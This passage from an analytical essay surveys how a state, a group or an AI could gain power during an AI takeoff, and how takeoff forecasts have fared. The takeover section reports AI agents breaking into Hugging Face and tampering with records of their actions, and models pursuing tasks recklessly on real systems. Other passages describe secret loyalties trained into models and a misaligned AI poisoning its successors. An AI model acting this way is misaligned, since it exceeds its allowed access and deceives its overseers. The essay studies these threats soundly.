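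*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a system can be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China can't observe each other's AI development well enough. They could miss a real bid for dominance or mistake ordinary work for one. An intelligence service with a 2% chance of a false alarm each month has a 52% chance of at least one in three years. A software intelligence explosion would be especially hard to see because it could run on existing chips. A government that waited for proof could act too late.

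Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might also be able to block their attack. He thinks the proposal reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because sabotage works only for the side that strikes first.

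Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. States would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone proposed it, and the right measures could make those threats more stable. This is a good answer to the charge that the proposal creates the danger, but it doesn't give either side a reliable way to know when the other is close to dominance.

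Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI and to make their own computers and infrastructure harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience over trying to win a race. Mazarr's case relies partly on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers a chance of domination. If AI research sped up sharply, those steps could come within weeks, and countries would need their defences ready beforehand.

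### What can wargames tell us?

Nobody can observe how governments would respond to a sudden lead in AI, so researchers have asked people to act it out. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises set on the "day after" the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the US government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a large advantage to whoever had it first wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

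That result supports Mazarr's worry that there is no agreed threshold for action. It provides little evidence about whether such an advantage would exist, because an exercise's designers have to decide in advance what the AI can do. If the referee rules that the AI can find every submarine, deterrence fails in the game only because of that ruling. Players also risk nothing, and a few sessions can't establish the probability of any outcome.

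Researchers can run many more war games if AI models play them. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, and their choices may have reflected the stories about war in their training data more than what a government would let an AI do.

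### Economic weight

A country could also try to dominate by becoming so rich that others had to do what it wanted. It would need an economy that outgrew the rest of the world, or control of something others couldn't do without, such as the best AI.

Wealth has given countries little control over nuclear powers. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together produce about 1,000 times as much as North Korea, according to Winter-Levy. Neither advantage has forced the weaker side to give way on issues it considers vital. Superior technology has also failed against opponents without nuclear weapons, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. A far larger AI advantage might succeed where these failed, but a state that can destroy its rival's cities can refuse almost any demand.

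The leader could gain much more power in places that no nuclear state would risk its own cities to defend. Goldstein and Salib think a country with much better AI could win proxy wars, which nuclear powers fight without nuclear weapons. If China had that advantage, for example, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory and remain independent, but it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea or to keep policing the world.

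A country that relied on a foreign AI for its hospitals, banks and factories would be easier to coerce, because the supplier could threaten to switch the AI off. How well that threat works depends on the country's alternatives. As long as open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models, the country could switch to one of them at a moderate cost. If the gap became very large, the country might have no good substitute.

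A company faces a further problem, because a government can tax it, regulate it or seize its data centres. The East India Company ruled much of India and had its own army, but the British government took over its territories in 1858, after a large rebellion. Wealth alone wouldn't protect an AI company from a state whose soldiers and police still obeyed it.

### Persuasion

An AI good enough at persuasion could get people to hand over power. It would have to change what people do, not just their stated opinions, and keep its influence while rivals and journalists argued against it.

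Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of persuasion in three experiments where 19 language models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it which approach to use increased it by up to 27%. Both had a larger effect than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the person. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

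This is good evidence that AI can shift opinions but weak evidence that it could win control of a country. The participants had agreed to talk to a model, and nobody was trying to change their minds back. Political parties would have AI too, and people would trust it less the more they suspected manipulation. Winter-Levy said that information operations against nuclear-armed states have had very mixed results.

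A small number of people would be easier to persuade than a whole population. Chan and colleagues warn that someone with secret access to the best AI could use it to try to persuade key decision-makers. An adviser who is right about everything else can become very influential, and a leader who takes an AI's advice every day may stop checking it. It would be enough for a general or minister to follow the AI's advice at the right moment.

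### Seizing a state from within

Coups have been fairly common. Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. About half succeeded, though few took place in rich, long-established democracies.

Every coup has depended on human cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet officials who had detained the president ordered an attack on the Russian parliament, but key units refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even established dictators need soldiers to fire, officials to collect taxes and engineers to run the power grid, so all of these people have some power to refuse.

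In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how AI could remove that restraint. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed whoever was in charge, a leader could ignore the law without persuading thousands of people to go along. The leader could also dismiss anyone who objected and still be able to govern.

They describe two further dangers. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models. If the government and army later used those models, or successors the models had helped build, the loyalty could spread through both institutions until the models acted on it together. A small group might also keep the most capable models to itself. It would then have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while the people meant to restrain it had weaker AI or none.

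For this route, the leader needs better access to AI than its domestic opponents, but it doesn't need to be ahead of other countries. A relatively small force of drones could be enough if everyone else was confused or afraid, since many coups have succeeded with a few military units while the rest stayed out of the way.

The main obstacle for now is that people still do most of this work. Armies buy equipment slowly, and robots can't yet replace most soldiers. A secret loyalty would also have to survive years of testing and retraining by people who might discover it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems so that none has sole access. These measures would be much easier to adopt before an army depended on AI, because afterwards the person with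 the most to lose from them might command that army.

### When AI takes power for itself

Unlike a coup, which leaves people in power, an AI takeover would leave power with an AI that pursues its own aims and that even its developers can't stop. The AI could use any of the same routes, but it would begin without legal authority or soldiers, so at first it would need people to work for it, whether or not they knew what they were working for.

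Automated research could make it easier for a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, to gain control. Chan and colleagues warn that such an AI could "poison" the development of its successors. If AI did nearly all the research, few people might understand the work well enough to notice. Later models could then behave well until governments and companies depended on them.

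People could still use AI to stage a coup even if AI were prevented from taking over by itself. An AI that reliably obeyed its owner would be less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to an owner who wanted to seize it. But someone who used unreliable AI to seize a country might lose control to it, having already removed the people who could have switched it off.

In 2026, several companies reported that their models had entered real computer systems during tests. In the OpenAI case described earlier, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information, and then tried to tamper with the records of their actions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation but had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic judged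 that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and ignored evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can cross boundaries their developers meant to enforce. The OpenAI case also shows that they can coordinate and interfere with evidence without being asked to. But keeping control of a system takes much more than entering it. An AI would have to keep running after its developer tried to shut it down, which would require computers elsewhere, money to pay for them, and some way to survive a search by companies and governments with their own AI. Chan and colleagues write that more capable systems might form persistent networks of this kind, but they do not claim that any have.

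### Losing power without a takeover

People could also lose power without any coup, attack or sudden lead, through the slow handover of decisions described at the start. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over more of these roles, institutions could keep growing while having less reason to do what people want.

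This differs from a coup because nobody has to plan it, and from an AI takeover because no AI has to seek power. It could happen even if every AI system involved did exactly what its users asked. It would also be harder to resist, because most people might never agree that something had gone wrong.

Governments that get their money from oil depend less on taxing their citizens, and many of them are authoritarian. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, so strong institutions may protect people even when the state needs their taxes less. However, Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army, and a government that could use AI for that work might not need them.

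## How have forecasts of takeoff fared so far?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of takeoff as a whole, because AI has not taken over AI research or gained control of a country. But many narrower forecasts have come due. Researchers can score dated predictions, such as a benchmark result or a company's revenue by the end of a year. They can ask panels for the probability of each premise, which shows where people disagree before the outcome is known. They can also compare a forecasting model's output with data that arrived later. These checks provide a lot of evidence about capability, some about AI research and very little about power.

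### How close was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* is easy to score because it contains many dated numbers. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the actual rate of progress on each measure with the rate in the scenario. A result of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In the scenario, for example, the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

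Overall, they found that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July 2026. Revenue did better than the other measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, and the gap later widened.

The overall figure depends on how one combines the measures. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75% for the original data. The result for time horizons was 1.04 against the trajectory the forecasters' model implied, but 0.66 against the one they had mistakenly drawn on their graph.

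A single average also doesn't show which measures matter most for takeoff. Second Thoughts objected that AI's uplift to research had reached only 17% of its predicted level, and that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The objection is serious because a fast takeoff depends on AI speeding up research. The shortfall was mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of the year was therefore close to what they had originally assumed for the start.

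Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says readers should think of the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures its writers considered possible. They therefore expected real progress to be slower, though even three quarters of the scenario's pace would be very fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

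Some contributors had expected a much longer wait. The forecasting company FutureSearch helped write the scenario's timeline forecast but published its disagreements the same day in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025). It argued that slow experiments would hold back automated research, that companies might put revenue ahead of research, and that a longer timeline would give governments more chances to intervene. Most of the disputed events are still in the future, so the grading can't yet show who was right.

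### Who underestimated AI?

Most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with several groups' forecasts. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as the advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

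Todd also scored his own forecasts. For two of the five formal ones he discusses, the result fell outside his range of uncertainty, both times because AI improved much faster than he expected. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The table shows some of the forecasts that Todd and others have scored. LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

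| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When will AI solve a famous open problem in mathematics? | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
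| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% (survey median) | 81% |

The last two rows come from a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks, though 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. So forecasters were not always too cautious, and they did quite well over a single year.

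A small error in the assumed growth rate becomes a large error in the forecast over time. If time horizons double every four months and a forecaster assumes seven, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 6 after two.

Strict scoring of individual predictions can give the opposite impression from Todd's. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, marks prominent predictions as either right or wrong. By September 2026, only one of the five it had settled was right, a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the failures was the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code passed 80% in May 2026, so the forecast missed its deadline but was still a fairly good guide to the direction and speed of change there. Five predictions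 chosen for their prominence are also a tiny and unrepresentative sample.

### Why panels still expect AGI late

LEAP's record on benchmarks resembles the one Todd describes. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But there were only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three.

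The panel is much more cautious about general ability. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. To meet the question's high standard, AGI had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

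Respondents to the same survey also rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. So faster progress on tests had changed their overall view only a little. However, most of the year's advances in mathematics came after this survey. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), and OpenAI's AI did so in 2026.

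Anyone whose date for AGI depended on slow progress in mathematics and programming now has good reason to choose an earlier one. But not every date should move by the amount the panel missed on benchmarks, because a panellist can underestimate how fast AI will learn to program and still be right that AI will take decades to match people in every occupation.

### What do economists expect?

Economists expect AI to bring little of the growth that a fast takeoff would. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Economists expected AI to improve significantly by 2030, but thought US growth, productivity and employment would stay close to their historical trends. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario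 of exceptionally rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

Even in that scenario, the experts expected the US economy to grow by only about 4% a year. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall. An economy growing at 4% a year doubles in about 18 years, whereas even a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, requires world output to double in four. So their rapid scenario combines fast progress in AI with economic growth too slow to count as a takeoff.

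Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, notices the same division among people who follow AI closely. Many who are not very worried about AI expect AGI within a few years but think it would take much longer to transform the physical world.

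So far, the forecasts of modest economic effects have been right. Todd was too cautious about capability but correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. This is only weak evidence about what happens after AI can do most jobs, because in every view described here, including that of *AI 2027*, capability improves well before the economy changes much.

### How the AI Futures Model missed

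The AI Futures Project also publishes a quantitative model and revises it every few months. The model estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach each of several milestones and how much AI speeds up research along the way. One early milestone is the Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The next important milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, and a later one is AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work.

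The hardest part is estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The model originally estimated this from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

A simplified version of the uplift method subtracts 1 from the uplift, which leaves only the gain from AI, and assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. But if uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff had reported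 that spring, the gain would only have to rise from 3 to 19, which takes 13 months and moves the arrival date eight months earlier.

All three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters still disagreed. After weighing the methods and other evidence, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland left a 10% chance that it would come after 2070.

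Their judgement matters as much as the formula. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo had already moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's horizons were growing faster than he had expected. Another reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

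In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. By this measure, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, although in February it had seemed far behind. Part of that reversal probably comes from the change in evidence, since the February figure was the forecasters' own estimate and the November one came from METR's work inside a single company.

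Events that a good forecaster gives a 4% chance happen about one time in 25, so a single miss doesn't discredit the model. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain, because METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of the increase at both ends of that range, the pace without AI would be between 1.06 and 1.4 times the earlier rate. Dividing the overall pace by the pace without AI gives AI's own contribution as a factor of between 1.2 (1.3/1.06) and 2.1 (3/1.4). At the low end, the model might not have been far wrong, but it clearly gave too low a probability to a speed-up of 1.7 arriving soon.

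### The revised forecasts

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues said they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development a lot. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The table shows the predictions from their different methods.

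| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
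| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in staff-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods assume that further automation won't speed up progress, so their dates could be too late. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use METR's assessment or Anthropic's data on its own staff. If Anthropic is unusual, or its employees exaggerate, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason.

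The February date deserves the least confidence because it comes only from the simulations that matched METR's estimate, less than 4% of those run with Kokotajlo's assumptions. If the model missed because part of it was wrong, those simulations may have the right speed-up for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They offer possible explanations for why the model missed but call the analysis highly preliminary.

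### Many revisions, one report

Other forecasters shortened their timelines in the same fortnight. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggested a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) called for an almost immediate halt. Both cited METR's report as their main evidence, as the AI Futures Project had.

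These revisions are therefore not independent. If five forecasters each have a 30% chance of being misled, the chance that all five are misled is about 0.2% when they use separate evidence, but could be as high as 30% when they all rely on the same report. The report behind these revisions is also partly redacted. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, points out that the public version leaves out the evidence that growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

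Mowshowitz thought that some people were overreacting and that many others were making a correction they should have made months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly their research was speeding up, so he saw little reason to wait for METR to confirm it. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

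Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he objects that METR studied only AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence late think AI will automate AI research but then lack the data to master other work, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about the second part of that view.

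He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR didn't rule out growth in experiment compute as a cause, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculated that doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

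Tadepalli's third argument concerns how much uplift AI would need to have provided. In the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. He suspects few people there would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, rather than go back from the latest AI to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only 1.3. However, GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding model, so the answer measures the gain over GPT-5.2, not the full gain over working without AI.

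Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind had recently caught up with the leaders, although its reported results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive, the company with the strongest internal models should have been hard to catch. He may be right about public models, but Anthropic's internal models could still be further ahead.

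His argument about other kinds of work is his strongest, because it holds even if METR is entirely right. It counts more against forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 than against forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher that year, and the two forecasts often appear together.

### Forecasts of control

Forecasts about power have almost no record to check. The best-known attempt to break the problem into steps is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI that seeks power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened: 65% that people could build AI capable of planning strategically in the real world, 80% that they would have strong reasons to, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, 65% that some systems would seek power with very damaging results,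 40% that this would go as far as disempowering humanity, and 95% that this would be a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

In 2023, a group of superforecasters assessed Carlsmith's premises and estimated a much lower overall risk than he had. Progress in AI has since made the first premise look more likely, but no event has yet tested the fifth, which is about control.

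METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow three times as fast as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the answers were much closer, at 20.5% and 18%. This small panel suggests that the two groups disagree partly about how soon AI will be able to do such research.

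The experts and superforecasters did not converge on what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they supposed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, because the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such events. With 18 participants the estimates are fragile, but they suggest that the two groups would still be far apart on whether faster AI research leads to upheaval, even if everyone accepted METR's later findings at Anthropic.

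In 2018, Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would build up over years. In a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be making the important decisions on Earth and a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

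In an interview with Patel the following week, Christiano said the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply at least a 30% chance that superintelligence built at full speed would take over. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano’s view as a 50% chance of disaster if development continues as fast as possible.

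Christiano helped develop the standard method of training models with human feedback, so he is worth listening to on whether developers can control what they build. But nobody, including him, has a track record on whether an AI could defeat a government.

### From benchmarks to power

People who forecast benchmarks well have shown that they can judge how fast AI is improving. That skill is relevant to forecasting whether AI will take control, since people who thought AI would stay weak had little reason to worry about it. But forecasting a takeover also requires judging how armies, companies and officials would react, and whether AI systems would try to take power at all. Superforecasters have a better record on politics and war but a worse one on AI, and neither group has shown that it can judge all of these together.

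Forecasters can also err in opposite directions on different kinds of question. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which group forecasts were generally accurate but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. So underestimating AI's test scores doesn't show that people are also underestimating the risk of a takeover.

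Waiting will reveal little about whether the takeover forecasts are right. The chance that next year passes without a takeover is 90% if the yearly risk is 10%, and 99% if it is 1%. A year without a takeover would therefore raise the odds of the lower estimate against the higher one by a factor of only 1.1. It would take about 24 such years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

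Forecasts of the steps before a takeover are much easier to test. If leading companies still depend on their human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has slowed them down, the AI Futures Project's central forecast will have been wrong. If AI has replaced those researchers but is still poor at most other jobs, Tadepalli's main objection will look right. Either result would also show how much weight to give the November revisions, long before anyone could test Christiano's warning.
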